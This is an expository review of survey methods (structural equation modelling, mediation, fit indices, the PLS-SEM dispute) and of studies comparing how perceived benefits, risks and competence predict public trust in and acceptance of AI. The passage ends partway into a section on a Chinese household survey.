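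Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) simulated this problem in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* and found that false positive rates were highest, nearly 100% in some cases, when samples were large and reliability was moderate. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove its bias. This is the main statistical argument for SEM, which estimates the error in each item and relates the latent variables rather than the raw scores. The correction depends on a correct measurement model, though, and a bad one can bias the results more than averaging the items would.

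### From one equation to a network

An SEM has a measurement part, which links items to latent variables, and a structural part, which links the latent variables to each other. Leaving out the equation for perceived risk, Gu and Zhang's structural part comes to three regressions:

- Trust = −.240 · Risk + .555 · Propensity to trust + error
- Attitude = .112 · Risk + .608 · Trust + error
- Acceptance = .395 · Trust + .397 · Attitude + error

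A variable that is an outcome in one equation and a predictor in another is a mediator, if the model has the causal directions right. Here, trust mediates between perceived risk and acceptance, and the indirect effect along that path is the product of its coefficients, −.240 × .395, or about −.09. Someone who sees one standard deviation more risk should be about a tenth of a standard deviation less willing to use medical AI because they trust it less. Researchers usually estimate the uncertainty of such a product by bootstrapping. They draw a new sample of the same size from their respondents, allowing repeats, recalculate the product, and do this thousands of times. Gu and Zhang did it 5,000 times and got an interval from −.156 to −.037.

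A total effect is the sum of the effects along all paths from one variable to another. Trust and attitude have almost equal direct effects on acceptance, at .395 and .397. But trust also affects attitude (.608), which adds an indirect effect of .608 × .397 = .24, so the total effect of trust is about .64. Ranking factors by direct effects can therefore give a different order than ranking them by total effects, and papers don't always make clear which they use.

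Gu and Zhang expected a negative coefficient from risk to attitude but found a positive one. The raw correlation between risk and attitude is almost zero (−.008). In the model, risk improves attitudes directly by .112 and worsens them through trust by .146 (.240 × .608), so the two effects nearly cancel. Perhaps people who follow medical AI closely see more of its dangers and also more of its merits. Or the model may have split a relationship of about zero into two opposite effects that don't exist separately. Gu and Zhang advise caution about the positive coefficient, which seems right.

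All these terms use the word "effect" because of the causal directions the researchers assumed when they drew the arrows. In the invented survey, the −.18 that runs through benefit is an indirect effect of risk only if seeing more risk makes people expect less benefit. If a general dislike of technology instead raises perceived risk and lowers perceived benefit, the same −.18 is the result of confounding. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (2025) points out that the correlations and the statistical test are identical in the two cases. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026), a South Korean study of mediation and moderation, acknowledges that a survey at a single point in time cannot establish causal order.

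### What good fit can and cannot show

SEM software compares the correlations or covariances in the data with those that the model implies, and summarises the difference in a statistic called chi-square. A model that fits exactly should have a chi-square close to its degrees of freedom, the number of ways in which the data could have contradicted it. Large samples make even slight misfit statistically significant, so researchers add indices that are less dependent on sample size. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom:

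RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (df × (*N* − 1)))

Gu and Zhang's full model has a chi-square of 1,526 with 912 degrees of freedom and 697 respondents, which gives a root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) of .031. Its comparative fit index (CFI) is .979. The CFI measures how much better the model fits the data than one in which all the items are unrelated, and its best value is 1.

By the usual rules, a CFI of at least .95 and an RMSEA of at most .06 indicate good fit. Boivin, Veilleux and colleagues (2026), in *A tutorial on evaluating confirmatory factor analysis with lavaan and dynamic*, explain that these cutoffs come from simulations that Hu and Bentler published in 1999, using models with three latent variables and five items for each. The cutoffs can be too lenient or too strict for other models. A newer method simulates cutoffs for each model a researcher tests. When Boivin and colleagues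 applied it to a 13-item questionnaire answered by 527 students, the questionnaire mostly met the fixed cutoffs but failed the tailored ones.

Fit indices are most useful for showing that a measurement model is wrong. In *What Needs Attention?*, Choudhuri, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2025) surveyed 238 software developers at GitHub and Microsoft about generative AI. They started with a framework that divides the influences on trust into five groups, such as control over the tool and expectations of it. The fit was poor, with an RMSEA of .104 and a CFI of .925. They then used exploratory factor analysis to regroup the items, dropped four that didn't clearly belong to any group, and arrived at four factors, one with only a single item. The RMSEA fell to .048 and the CFI rose to .982. But they seem to have tested the new model on the same responses they used to develop it, so the improvement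 is weaker evidence than a good fit among new respondents would be.

A model can fit the data well even if its predictors explain little. The invented regression of trust on benefit and risk has no degrees of freedom, so it would fit any three correlations perfectly, yet it leaves 74% of the variance in trust unexplained. Good fit also can't establish the direction of the arrows, since a model with some of them reversed may fit just as well.

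A model can fit well overall but poorly match the data on the relationship that matters most. In Gu and Zhang's model, the total effect of risk on acceptance is about −.11. The model also accounts for people with a high propensity to trust seeing slightly more risk, so it implies a correlation between risk and acceptance of roughly −.06. The correlation in the data is +.05. This gap is small, and the overall fit stays good because the model reproduces hundreds of other correlations well. But the gap affects the paper's main claim, that risk reduces acceptance by reducing trust, because people in this sample who saw more risk were no less willing to use medical AI.

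### The dispute over partial least squares

Gu and Zhang used covariance-based SEM, which looks for the loadings and coefficients that together best reproduce the covariances among all the items. Many studies of trust in AI use partial least squares (PLS-SEM) instead. It makes a score for each belief as a weighted sum of the answers, such as

*ξ* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃

and then runs ordinary regressions among these scores. The equation for a latent variable had an error term for each item. This one has none, so whatever error is in the answers is also in the score.

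*Unpacking the dual-path trust mechanism driving students' continuance intention toward campus GenAI* (2026) gives typical reasons for choosing PLS-SEM: the aim is to predict rather than to confirm a theory, the answers need not follow a normal distribution, and the method is well established for complex chains of mediation. *Determinants of AI Adoption in Saudi Arabian Healthcare Institutions* (2026) also cites its small sample of 119 people for a model with ten constructs. *AI overuse in education extending the technology acceptance model* (2026) describes the two methods as complementary.

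Critics reply that most of these studies treat their scales as measures of latent variables, which PLS-SEM does not estimate. In *Why researchers should be cautious about using PLS-SEM*, Henseler, Schuberth and colleagues (2025) constructed an example in which the true effects are known. A marketing tactic slightly increases buyers' intention to buy again (.15), trust strongly increases it (.81), and the tactic and trust correlate at −.76. When two imperfect survey items measure trust, PLS-SEM underestimates the effect of trust by 38% and wrongly estimates the effect of the tactic as negative.

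The two-predictor formula shows why. The two items together have a reliability of .72, which shrinks every correlation with trust by about 15%. With these smaller correlations, the formula gives about .50 for trust and −.15 for the tactic. Covariance-based SEM and consistent PLS, a corrected version of PLS, avoid this error. Jörg Henseler had defended PLS against similar criticism in 2014, so the debate is not simply between two fixed sides.

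Rönkkö, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Marketing or methodology?*, argue that PLS is only a way of weighting items before a regression, and that the weights rarely help. In three public data sets, the PLS scores were nearly identical to simple sums, apart from one scale with a bad item that researchers would normally remove. The weights also tend to exaggerate weak relationships in small samples, because PLS gives more weight to items that happen to correlate with the other variables in the model. In their simulations with 100 respondents, covariance-based SEM had no such bias. This undermines the argument that PLS-SEM is especially suitable for small samples.

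Hair, Sarstedt and colleagues (2024), in *Going beyond the untold facts in PLS–SEM and moving forward*, defend PLS-SEM. They object that the critics rely on extreme cases, such as a variable that a sensible theory would not include because it correlates with nothing else in the model. They also argue that PLS weights protect against bad items. When they added three items of random numbers to a customer satisfaction scale, the coefficient from satisfaction to loyalty stayed at .489 with PLS weights but fell to .133 with equal weights.

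That is an advantage over careless averaging, but a factor analysis would also have exposed the random items. The defence is less convincing for ordinary error in ordinary items, the subject of Henseler and colleagues' example. In *Beware of the Woozle effect and belief perseverance in the PLS-SEM literature!*, Henseler, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue that the belief that PLS-SEM can estimate latent variables has survived through repeated citation. They compare PLS-SEM users to Winnie-the-Pooh, who follows his own footprints around a bush and mistakes them for a strange animal's tracks.

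In studies of trust in AI, the effect of measurement error depends on the scales. If two scales each have a reliability of .90, error reduces the correlation between them by 10%, which rarely changes a conclusion. When scales are short and predictors such as benefit, usefulness and competence overlap strongly, error can change the order of the predictors' weights or even the sign of one. Choudhuri and colleagues used PLS-SEM and found that the quality of an AI tool's output had a weight of .60 for trust, while its alignment with the developer's goals had .24 and its practical and educational value .14. The lead of output quality is large enough to take seriously, but the difference between the other two is not, especially since a single item measured goal alignment.

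### Effects that differ between people

Mediation concerns the path by which one variable affects another. Moderation means that the size of an effect depends on a third variable. Researchers test for it by adding a product to the regression:

Trust = *b*₁ · Benefit + *b*₂ · Risk + *b*₃ · (Benefit × Risk) + error

The weight of benefit is now *b*₁ + *b*₃ · Risk, so it depends on how much risk a person sees. If *b*₁ is .45 and *b*₃ is −.10, an extra standard deviation of expected benefit raises trust by .55 among people who see one standard deviation less risk than average, and by .35 among people who see one standard deviation more.

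Some claims about trust need an interaction term, which multiplies two beliefs together. An ordinary regression only adds the weighted beliefs, so high ability can make up for a lack of integrity, which Mayer and colleagues doubted. A test of moderation could check whether a good trial raises trust in Maria's app less among patients who know about the commission. Such tests need many respondents, partly because multiplying two scales compounds their measurement errors. If two uncorrelated scales each have a reliability of .80, their product has a reliability of about .64. A study that finds no moderation may therefore have been too small to detect it.

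### Small samples and trivial effects

It helps to know how precise the weights are before comparing them. Choudhuri and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 95 respondents and had 238. But such calculations usually give the sample needed to detect whether all the predictors together explain any variation in the outcome, and estimating each weight accurately takes more people. Practical and educational value had a weight of .14, with an interval from .01 to .26, so its influence on developers' trust could be almost nothing or fairly substantial.

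Large surveys have the opposite problem, because even tiny correlations can be statistically significant. A result is significant at the usual level if one at least as large would occur less than 5% of the time when the true value is zero. For a single correlation, the threshold is roughly 2 divided by the square root of the number of respondents, or about .13 for 238 people and .07 for Gu and Zhang's 697. For the 48,340 people in Gillespie and colleagues' survey, it is about .009, or a little more because people in the same country tend to give similar answers. A correlation of .009 accounts for less than a hundredth of one percent of the variance in trust. In a survey of that size, nearly every belief measured will be a significant predictor, so only the size of the coefficients can show which ones matter.

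In Gu and Zhang's survey, people who had used medical AI rated its risks at 4.12 out of 7 on average, and people who had not used it rated them at 3.91. The difference is statistically significant (*p* = .044) but small, at 0.15 standard deviations, and it would not have been significant with half as many respondents.

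## Do perceived benefits count for more than perceived risks in public trust?

In the 47-country survey by Gillespie and colleagues, expected benefits have almost three times the weight of perceived risks in predicting trust in AI (.23 and −.08). Benefits also tend to be the stronger predictor in studies of particular AI systems, but risk has a larger role there. The small weight of risk in the survey is harder to explain, given that 79% of people are at least moderately concerned about risks.

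### How the survey measured benefits, risks and trust

Gillespie and colleagues recruited between 1,001 and 1,098 people in each country from online research panels and matched them to national statistics on age, gender and region. They report that the samples had slightly too few people over 65 in eight countries and too many city dwellers in three. Half of all respondents had a university education, and graduates trust AI more than other people do, so the survey may overstate the public's trust. This is a bigger problem for the percentages than for the coefficients, which describe how differences between respondents are related.

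The survey randomly assigned each respondent to answer about one of four subjects. Of those asked about AI in health care, 52% were willing to trust it, compared with 45% for AI in general, 44% for generative AI and 42% for AI in hiring and promotion. The groups should otherwise be alike, so the subject itself must account for most of the difference. Gillespie and colleagues attribute the higher trust in health care AI to the direct benefit of better diagnosis, combined with people's trust in medical professionals. The survey can't separate these two reasons, because health care differs from hiring in both respects.

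The researchers measured perceived benefit by asking how far people expected 12 good outcomes, such as greater efficiency, lower costs and less time spent on repetitive tasks. They measured perceived risk by asking how concerned people were about 13 bad outcomes, such as hacking, job losses and misinformation. But people can be deeply concerned about a harm they think is unlikely, or expect one without being very concerned, as a retired person might with job losses. If the researchers had asked how likely each harm was, they might have found a different weight for perceived risk.

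The trust questions measured people's willingness to rely on an AI system's output, share information with it, and trust it. A separate set measured perceived trustworthiness, such as whether people believe AI applications produce accurate output and are safe to use. The model's "trust" variable combines both sets, so its coefficients reflect both willingness and belief. Acceptance is a separate outcome, measured by how far people accept or approve of AI use.

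### From trust to acceptance

In the model, trust has a coefficient of .43 on acceptance. Each of the four pathways affects acceptance both directly and through trust. For benefits, the direct effect is .22 and the indirect effect is .23 × .43 = .10, for a total of .32. For risks, the direct effect is −.05 and the indirect effect is −.08 × .43 = −.03, for a total of about −.08.

| Pathway | Effect on trust | Direct effect on acceptance | Effect on acceptance through trust | Total effect on acceptance |
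|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | .62 | .17 | .27 | .44 |
| Benefits | .23 | .22 | .10 | .32 |
| Knowledge | .11 | .12 | .05 | .17 |
| Risks | −.08 | −.05 | −.03 | −.08 |

Perceived benefits therefore affect acceptance almost four times as strongly as perceived risks do, a slightly larger ratio than for trust. About two thirds of the effect of benefits on acceptance is direct rather than through trust. This is consistent with many people accepting the use of AI despite being wary of it. Institutional confidence, by contrast, affects acceptance mostly through trust.

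The model explains 79% of the variance in trust and 72% of the variance in acceptance, which is very high for attitudes, and some of the questions probably overlap. For example, one statement about regulation was that there are enough safeguards to make the respondent "feel comfortable" with the use of AI. Feeling comfortable with AI is close to trusting it, so the institutional pathway has an advantage over the other three in predicting trust.

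Gillespie and colleagues report that the results resemble those of the model in their previous report, based on a 2022 survey of 17 countries. The pattern therefore also appears in a larger and more varied set of countries, and after ChatGPT made generative AI familiar. But the same team ran both surveys and reused many of the questions, so the agreement can't show whether asking about risk differently would give the same result.

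### Why people in emerging economies trust AI more

The share of people willing to trust AI ranges from 25% in Finland to 79% in Nigeria. Gillespie and colleagues attribute the higher trust in emerging economies to AI's greater relative benefits there, for instance where there are few doctors. More people do expect benefits from AI in emerging economies (90%) than in advanced ones (79%).

In their own model, institutions account for more of the effect. If answers follow a bell curve, we can estimate this by converting the difference between two percentages into standard deviations and multiplying it by the coefficient for trust. The estimate is rough, partly because the table uses views of regulation to represent the whole institutional pathway.

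| Belief | Emerging economies | Advanced economies | Difference in standard deviations | Coefficient on trust | Predicted difference in trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current laws and safeguards are adequate | 55% | 37% | 0.46 | .62 | 0.28 |
| AI will bring benefits | 90% | 79% | 0.47 | .23 | 0.11 |
| Moderate or high knowledge of AI | 64% | 46% | 0.46 | .11 | 0.05 |
| Concerned about AI's risks | 78% | 79% | −0.03 | −.08 | 0.00 |

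The predicted differences add up to 0.44 standard deviations, close to the actual difference in trust of 0.46 (57% against 39%). The close match is partly expected, because the data used to estimate the coefficients include the differences between countries. By this arithmetic, beliefs about regulation account for almost two thirds of the predicted difference and expected benefits for a quarter.

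Concern about risk doesn't explain why people in emerging economies trust AI more, because people in both groups of countries are equally concerned. People in emerging economies are also more likely to have experienced or observed job losses due to AI (46% against 34%).

Another possibility is that people in some countries are more likely to agree with any survey statement. That would raise their reported trust, expected benefits and approval of the laws. It should also raise their reported concern about risks, but this is no higher in emerging economies. That is some evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, since people there could be less concerned than their answers suggest.

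### Scans, chatbots and medical AI

For *Exploring the impact of patients' risk-benefit and knowledge perceptions on trust* (published January 2026), Alipanahzadeh, Eikefjord and Korbmacher surveyed 961 American adults about AI tools that analyse medical scans. Perceived benefit had a coefficient of .64 on trust, compared with −.25 for perceived risk and .17 for knowledge of AI. The results were almost identical for men and women.

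They also measured acceptance by asking whether people would consent to their clinician using such tools, or would prefer it. Trust had a coefficient of .49 on this outcome. The total effects, direct and indirect combined, were .59 for benefit and −.25 for risk. The effect of benefit was more than twice as large, but the effect of risk was far from negligible.

The questions may exaggerate perceived benefit's lead over perceived risk. Several of the seven benefit statements are about competence, such as that the tools can help identify disease correctly or recommend reliable treatments. The trust statements include trust in the tools' accuracy and in their "predictive and diagnostic ability", so they mostly measure perceived trustworthiness. Someone who thinks the tools diagnose well will almost automatically agree with both sets. The risk questions are much more general, such as how great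 the potential risk of using the tools is. A specific question about missed tumours would have more in common with a statement about diagnostic accuracy.

*User Intent to Use DeepSeek for Healthcare Purposes and their Trust* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Shamszare, 2025) surveyed 556 people in India, the United Kingdom and the United States who had used the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in the previous two weeks. Perceived usefulness predicted trust with a coefficient of .52, and ease of use with a coefficient of .36. Trust, which again mostly meant perceived trustworthiness, predicted the intention to use DeepSeek for health purposes with a coefficient of .45.

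Risk has a coefficient of +.20 on intention to use DeepSeek. The sign is positive because the researchers reversed the risk scale before the analysis, so people who saw *less* risk were more willing to use DeepSeek. This direct effect is slightly larger than that of usefulness (.17), but usefulness has a larger total effect (.40) when its effect through trust is included. The researchers left out any path from risk to trust, so risk could not have an indirect effect in their model, and its total effect is just the direct .20. We therefore can't tell from this study whether usefulness matters more than risk for trust.

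The effect of risk was also curved. If we take the estimates literally, an extra standard deviation of perceived risk is associated with a drop in intention of about .44 among people who already see one standard deviation more risk than average, and with almost no drop among people who see one standard deviation less. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that there may be a threshold. Everyone in the sample had recently chosen to use DeepSeek, so it excluded anyone whom the risks had put off altogether. The curve and the makeup of the sample both suggest that risk could matter more to the public than to the typical user.

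Gu and Zhang's Chinese survey found a coefficient of −.24 from perceived risk to trust, but it did not include perceived benefit as a predictor, so it can't show which of the two matters more. The strongest predictor of perceived risk was worry that AI will weaken the human side of care (.24), followed by worries about fairness (.20), transparency (.19), accountability (.17), privacy (.15) and safety (.09). These coefficients add up to about 1, so someone who is one standard deviation more worried than average about all six should see about one standard deviation more risk and, through that, have about a quarter of a standard deviation less trust.

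In the raw data, however, the six worries correlate strongly with perceived risk (.67 to .75) but at most weakly with trust (−.15 to +.04). People who worried more about privacy were somewhat more willing to use medical AI (.24). Perhaps people start to think seriously about what happens to their medical data once they expect to hand it over.

| Study | Respondents | Benefit or usefulness to trust | Risk to trust | Trust to acceptance |
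|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | 48,340 people in 47 countries | .23 | −.08 | .43 |
| Alipanahzadeh and colleagues | 961 adults in the US | .64 | −.25 | .49 |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 556 DeepSeek users in three countries | .52 | No path in the model | .45 |
| Gu and Zhang | 697 people in China | No benefit scale | −.24 | .40 |

The coefficients from trust to acceptance are similar in all four studies, but those for benefit and risk differ. Risk has about three times as much weight in the two 2026 studies, one on scans and one on medical AI in China, as in the 47-country survey, though neither finds that risk outweighs benefit.

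### Overlap with other beliefs

One reason risk has a small coefficient is that it overlaps with other predictors. Alipanahzadeh and colleagues published the correlations among the scales in their study of AI in radiology, which makes it possible to test this. Trust correlates at .81 with benefit and at −.54 with risk, and benefit and risk correlate at −.46. From these correlations, a regression with both predictors gives standardized weights of .71 for benefit and −.21 for risk, so risk loses more than half of its association with trust while benefit keeps most of its own.

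The variance explained shows the same thing more clearly:

- Risk alone explains 29% of the variance in trust.
- Benefit alone explains 65%.
- Together they explain 69%.

Risk therefore adds only about 4 percentage points to what benefit already explains, whereas benefit adds 40 to what risk explains. The remaining 25 points are shared between the two. A researcher who looks only at the coefficients will miss this shared part and may conclude that risk hardly matters. The correlations don't show whether the shared part is due to risk, benefit or something that influences both.

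In the 47-country survey, overlap with institutional confidence, which is also in the model, probably reduces the weight of risk further. One statement about institutions was that there are sufficient governance processes to protect against problems from AI, and agreeing with it comes close to saying that the risks are under control. The coefficient of −.08 for risk therefore compares people who differ in their concerns but are equally confident that those concerns are being addressed. Benefits also lose weight in the model. Expecting or experiencing benefits correlates with trust at .42 to .57, but the coefficient for expected benefits is only .23.

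Overlap between predictors doesn't always shrink the coefficient for risk. In Gu and Zhang's data, risk correlates with trust at only −.16, but its coefficient is −.24. People with a high propensity to trust see slightly more risk, which partly hides the negative relationship between risk and trust until the model accounts for propensity. So the gap between −.08 and −.24 may be due more to the other predictors in the two models than to differences between the people surveyed.

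### Do too many people share the same concerns?

A belief that everyone holds can't explain why some people trust AI more than others. If everyone were equally worried about hacking, that worry would have zero correlation with trust, even if it had reduced everyone's trust by the same amount. In the 47-country survey, 85% of people were at least moderately concerned about cybersecurity and 83% about losing human contact.

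Near-universal concern about risk can't explain why benefits have the larger coefficient, because people agreed slightly more about the benefits by this measure. Overall, 83% of respondents had at least moderate expectations of benefit, and 79% had at least moderate concerns about risk. Near-universal concern also can't explain the weak correlation in China, where Gu and Zhang's respondents disagreed a lot about how risky medical AI is. Their average perceived risk was 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1.4.

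Differences between countries may explain part of why perceived benefits predict trust more strongly than perceived risks. Gillespie and colleagues estimated one model for everyone, so their coefficients reflect differences between countries as well as between people within a country. Trust, expected benefits and confidence in the laws are all higher in emerging economies than in advanced ones, which strengthens the correlations among them. Concern about risk hardly differs between the two groups, so its correlation with trust isn't strengthened in the same way. A person in Nigeria and a person in Finland may differ in trust for dozens of reasons, and any reason that also affects expected benefits makes benefits look more important. Estimating the model separately within each country would remove this effect. If the coefficient for benefits then fell much closer to the one for risks, differences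 between countries would account for a good part of the gap.

### Personal gains and harms to society

Many of the harms that Gillespie and colleagues asked about, such as misinformation, job losses and environmental damage, would affect society as a whole, while many of the benefits, such as saving time on dull tasks, go directly to the user. Someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot's summary of a long document has little reason to consider how chatbots affect elections. People were also more likely to have experienced or observed the benefits (73%) than the negative outcomes (43%).

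If this explains the small weight of risk, studies that measure the perceived risks of a particular use should find a larger weight, and they do. The coefficient is −.25 for AI in radiology, where respondents rated the risk of using the tools. In the DeepSeek study, the risk scale mostly reflects one statement, that using DeepSeek "will put my work or myself at risk". Risk has as large a direct effect on intention there as usefulness does. But none of these studies included institutional confidence, so their larger coefficients could equally be due to less overlap between predictors.

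If this explanation is right, perceived risk should affect acceptance more than trust. People may ignore harms to society when they decide whether to rely on a system themselves, but they should consider those harms when they decide whether to approve of its use in society. In the 47-country model, however, risk has the same total effect on acceptance and trust (−.08). People may have answered the acceptance question with their own use in mind. If they did not, the distinction between personal gains and harms to society explains less than it seems to.

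### Are people indifferent to the risks?

The coefficient for perceived risk may be small because concern leads people to demand rules more than it leads them to avoid the technology. In the 47-country survey, 70% of respondents said that AI needs regulation, and 83% said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if there were assurances such as human oversight, accuracy checks and clear accountability. A simpler explanation is that people don't care much about the risks and report concern only because doing so is easy, but that fits less well with their support for safeguards.

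Changes over time also count against indifference. Gillespie and colleagues asked some questions in the same way in 17 countries in 2022 and 2024. The share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43%, and the share who saw them as trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%. Over the same period:

- the share who felt worried about AI rose from 49% to 62%;
- concern about its risks rose in nine countries and fell in none;
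- perceived benefits did not change in most countries;
- the average rating of current laws stayed the same, as did people's average rating of their own knowledge.

Of these beliefs, the ones about risk changed most clearly in the direction that would reduce trust, but the model's coefficient for risk, −.08, is too small to explain the fall. Willingness to rely on AI dropped by about 0.23 standard deviations, by the same conversion as before. If concern about risk rose as much as worry did, by about 0.33 standard deviations, trust would fall by 0.03 standard deviations under the model, roughly an eighth of the actual drop.

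Risk may therefore matter more for changes in trust over time than for differences between people at one moment. Alternatively, confidence in the companies behind AI may have fallen even though views of the law did not. The two surveys also questioned different people. Gillespie and colleagues think people have used AI more and learned its limits, including its tendency to make things up. If so, the main change was in beliefs about competence, which have no separate pathway in the model. A survey that followed the same people for two years could distinguish these explanations by showing whether trust fell most among those whose concern rose most.

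### What happened with genetically modified food

Researchers had a similar argument about genetically modified (GM) food in the 1990s. Most experts thought Europeans rejected it because they misjudged the risks, and recommended better risk information from trusted sources. In *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004) argued that the lack of any obvious benefit was the bigger problem. In group discussions in ten countries, people asked why anyone needed to change food that was already good and plentiful.

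They tested the idea with a 1999 survey in 17 European countries. They measured whether people thought GM food should be encouraged, which is closer to acceptance than to trust. They left out people who were neutral or didn't know, and grouped the rest by whether they saw benefits and whether they saw risks.

| Group | Share of respondents | Share who would encourage GM food |
|---|---|---|
| Sees benefits and no risks | 14% | 81% |
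| Sees benefits and risks | 18% | 52% |
| Sees neither | 6% | 27% |
| Sees risks and no benefits | 62% | 17% |

Among people who saw risks, support for GM food was 35 percentage points higher if they also saw benefits. Among people who saw no benefits, support was only 10 points higher if they also saw no risks. If these differences reflect causes, convincing the largest group, who saw risks but no benefits, that GM food was safe would have raised their support from 17% to about 27%, and convincing them that it was useful would have raised it to about 52%. Gaskell and colleagues compare this with mobile phones, which people kept buying because they were useful, despite reports that they might damage the brain.

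The study supports the view that benefits count for more than risks in acceptance, though its authors say their account of how people decide is speculative. They formed it after seeing the data and did not separately measure how important risks and benefits were to each respondent. Some respondents may also have denied the benefits of GM food and exaggerated its risks because they already disliked it.

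Perceived risk was more closely connected with trust than with support. Gaskell and colleagues measured trust by asking whether government, industry and shops were doing a good job for society with biotechnology. Among people who saw benefits, each extra point on this scale raised the odds of seeing no risk by about 50%. Among people who saw risks, it raised the odds of also seeing benefits by about 28%. In this study, trust in the organisations was therefore more closely related to perceived risk than to perceived benefit, although the researchers treated trust as a predictor of these beliefs, not an outcome.

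The precedent is also less reassuring for AI developers because perceiving risks lowered support for GM food by 29 points among people who saw benefits, compared with 10 points among people who saw none. A regression confirmed that perceived risks mattered more as perceived benefits grew, even after controlling for trust, scientific knowledge, gender, education and general optimism about technology. The researchers interpret this to mean that people who see no point in a product reject it without thinking much about its risks, while those who see a benefit go on to consider what could go wrong.

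Most Europeans in 1999 saw no benefit in GM food, but 83% of people in the 47-country survey expect at least moderate benefits from AI. If people judge AI as they judged GM food, risk should matter to most of them. None of the four statistical models of AI attitudes in this section includes an interaction between benefit and risk, so a small average coefficient for risk could hide a large effect among people who expect a lot from AI and almost none among those who expect nothing.

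## How much does perceived competence count, compared with good intentions and integrity?

People who think AI is competent expect more good from it and are more willing to use it. But competence doesn't clearly count for more than good intentions or integrity. In a large Chinese survey, perceived integrity predicts expected benefits as well as perceived competence does, and only perceived good intentions are clearly linked to lower perceived risk. Among Americans, seeing AI as warm predicts trust about as well as seeing it as competent does. Experiments provide stronger evidence for competence as a cause of trust, partly because it is easier for researchers to make a system less accurate than to make it seem less caring.

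### Performance in the pooled studies

In 2023 Kaplan and colleagues published *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a meta-analysis that combined the results of 65 articles. It sorted the possible influences on trust into characteristics of the person, the AI system and the situation, and all three groups predicted trust. Among the characteristics of the AI system, reliability and anthropomorphism (human-like qualities, or people's tendency to see them) were both significant predictors. The researchers concluded that some influences on trust have no bearing on how well the AI performs.

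*Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context* (Yu, 2025) includes a later and larger meta-analysis that estimates the size of each influence. The analysis combined 592 results from 120 studies and corrected the correlations for measurement error.

| Feature of the AI system | Correlation with trust | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the information it gives | .37 | .26 to .48 |
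| Anthropomorphism | .32 | .22 to .42 |
| Quality of the interaction | .31 | .10 to .53 |
| Transparency | .26 | .21 to .31 |
| Performance | .24 | .18 to .30 |

Performance comes last, which is surprising because it is the driver that the main models agree on most. But most of the intervals overlap, so another set of studies could easily produce a different order. The categories also divide competence oddly. Performance includes ease of use as well as accuracy and reliability, while the precision of a system's answers, which most people would call part of its competence, belongs to information quality. None of the five categories is benevolence or integrity, so the table can't be used to rank either one against competence.

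The correlation of .24 is also an average of very different results. Yu estimates that the true correlation between performance and trust is below −.09 in about a tenth of settings and above .56 in another tenth. Some of this spread probably comes from how far apart researchers set the accuracy of the systems they compare. If one group uses a system that is right 95% of the time and the other uses one that is right 50% of the time, accuracy will correlate with trust much more strongly than if the two systems are right 95% and 90% of the time.

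### Is the AI better than a person at the task?

Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, combined 287 experimental results, from over 119,000 people, comparing acceptance of AI with acceptance of a human doing the same task. On average, people slightly preferred the human, by 0.15 standard deviations. When they perceived the AI as more capable than humans at the task, their acceptance of it was 0.475 standard deviations higher, with the other features of the AI, the task and the users held constant. That is enough to turn the average preference for humans into a preference for AI, and it is the largest coefficient of any AI feature in the analysis.

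It also rests on little data. Only 21 of the 287 results fall into the "more capable" group, and the other 266 include studies that didn't specify how capable the AI was. Li and colleagues define acceptance broadly enough to include positive beliefs about an AI system's capabilities, so in some of the studies capability may be both a factor used to explain acceptance and part of what was measured as acceptance.

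Reliability, meaning a low error rate, had no detectable effect (−.08). This may be because people care less about an AI system's error rate than about whether it is wrong more often than a person would be. That would fit Wisniewski and colleagues' argument that whether it is sensible to trust a system depends on the alternative.

The analysis has no measure of benevolence or integrity, but it does show that acceptance of AI was 0.20 standard deviations lower for tasks that involve moral judgement and 0.23 lower for tasks that involve sensitive personal data. Such tasks raise concerns beyond skill, since a hospital's system could be excellent at reading scans and still pass them on to an insurer.

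A second meta-analysis, Qin and colleagues' *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), suggests that capability matters a lot for some tasks and hardly at all for others. It covers 442 results from 163 studies. The outcome is again a comparison, people's preference for AI over humans. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated how capable AI seems in each context and how much the task needs personalisation, meaning attention to the individual case. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when it seemed more capable than humans and the task didn't need personalisation. Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations.

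The averages for all four combinations are more informative. The table shows them after Qin and colleagues removed eight outliers. Positive numbers mean that people preferred AI.

| | Little need for personalisation | High need for personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems highly capable | +0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

When a task needs little personalisation, such as forecasting a product's sales or working out which period a painting comes from, the preference for AI is 0.74 standard deviations stronger if AI seems highly capable. When the task needs personalisation, capability makes almost no difference. Splitting the ratings at the median shows the same pattern, with a difference of 0.90 for tasks that need little personalisation and 0.04 for tasks that need it. In MIT's *How we really judge AI*, Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, also concludes that people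 prefer AI only if it seems highly capable and the task needs little personalisation.

This is a problem for any claim that competence has one fixed weight. A survey would find that competence matters a great deal if it asked about sales forecasts, and might find that it barely matters if it asked about psychotherapy. But there is less evidence for the second column, because the combination of high capability and high personalisation rests on only 27 results from 14 samples. The coders' ratings may also differ from what the participants believed. The studies date from 2000 to 2022, so few participants can have used today's chatbots, which adapt their answers to what users tell them about themselves. If people have come to see personalisation as something AI does well, capability may now count in more tasks than it did.

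### Competence, benevolence and integrity in one survey

Comparing the three beliefs directly requires measuring all of them in the same people. Ding, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Risk Reduction*, did this with a household survey in China. Between October 2024 and February 2025, interviewers visited homes in 31 provinces and collected 10,294 valid responses from people aged 18 to 70. The main analysis excludes people who answered "do not know" to key questions, which leaves 6,617 responses.

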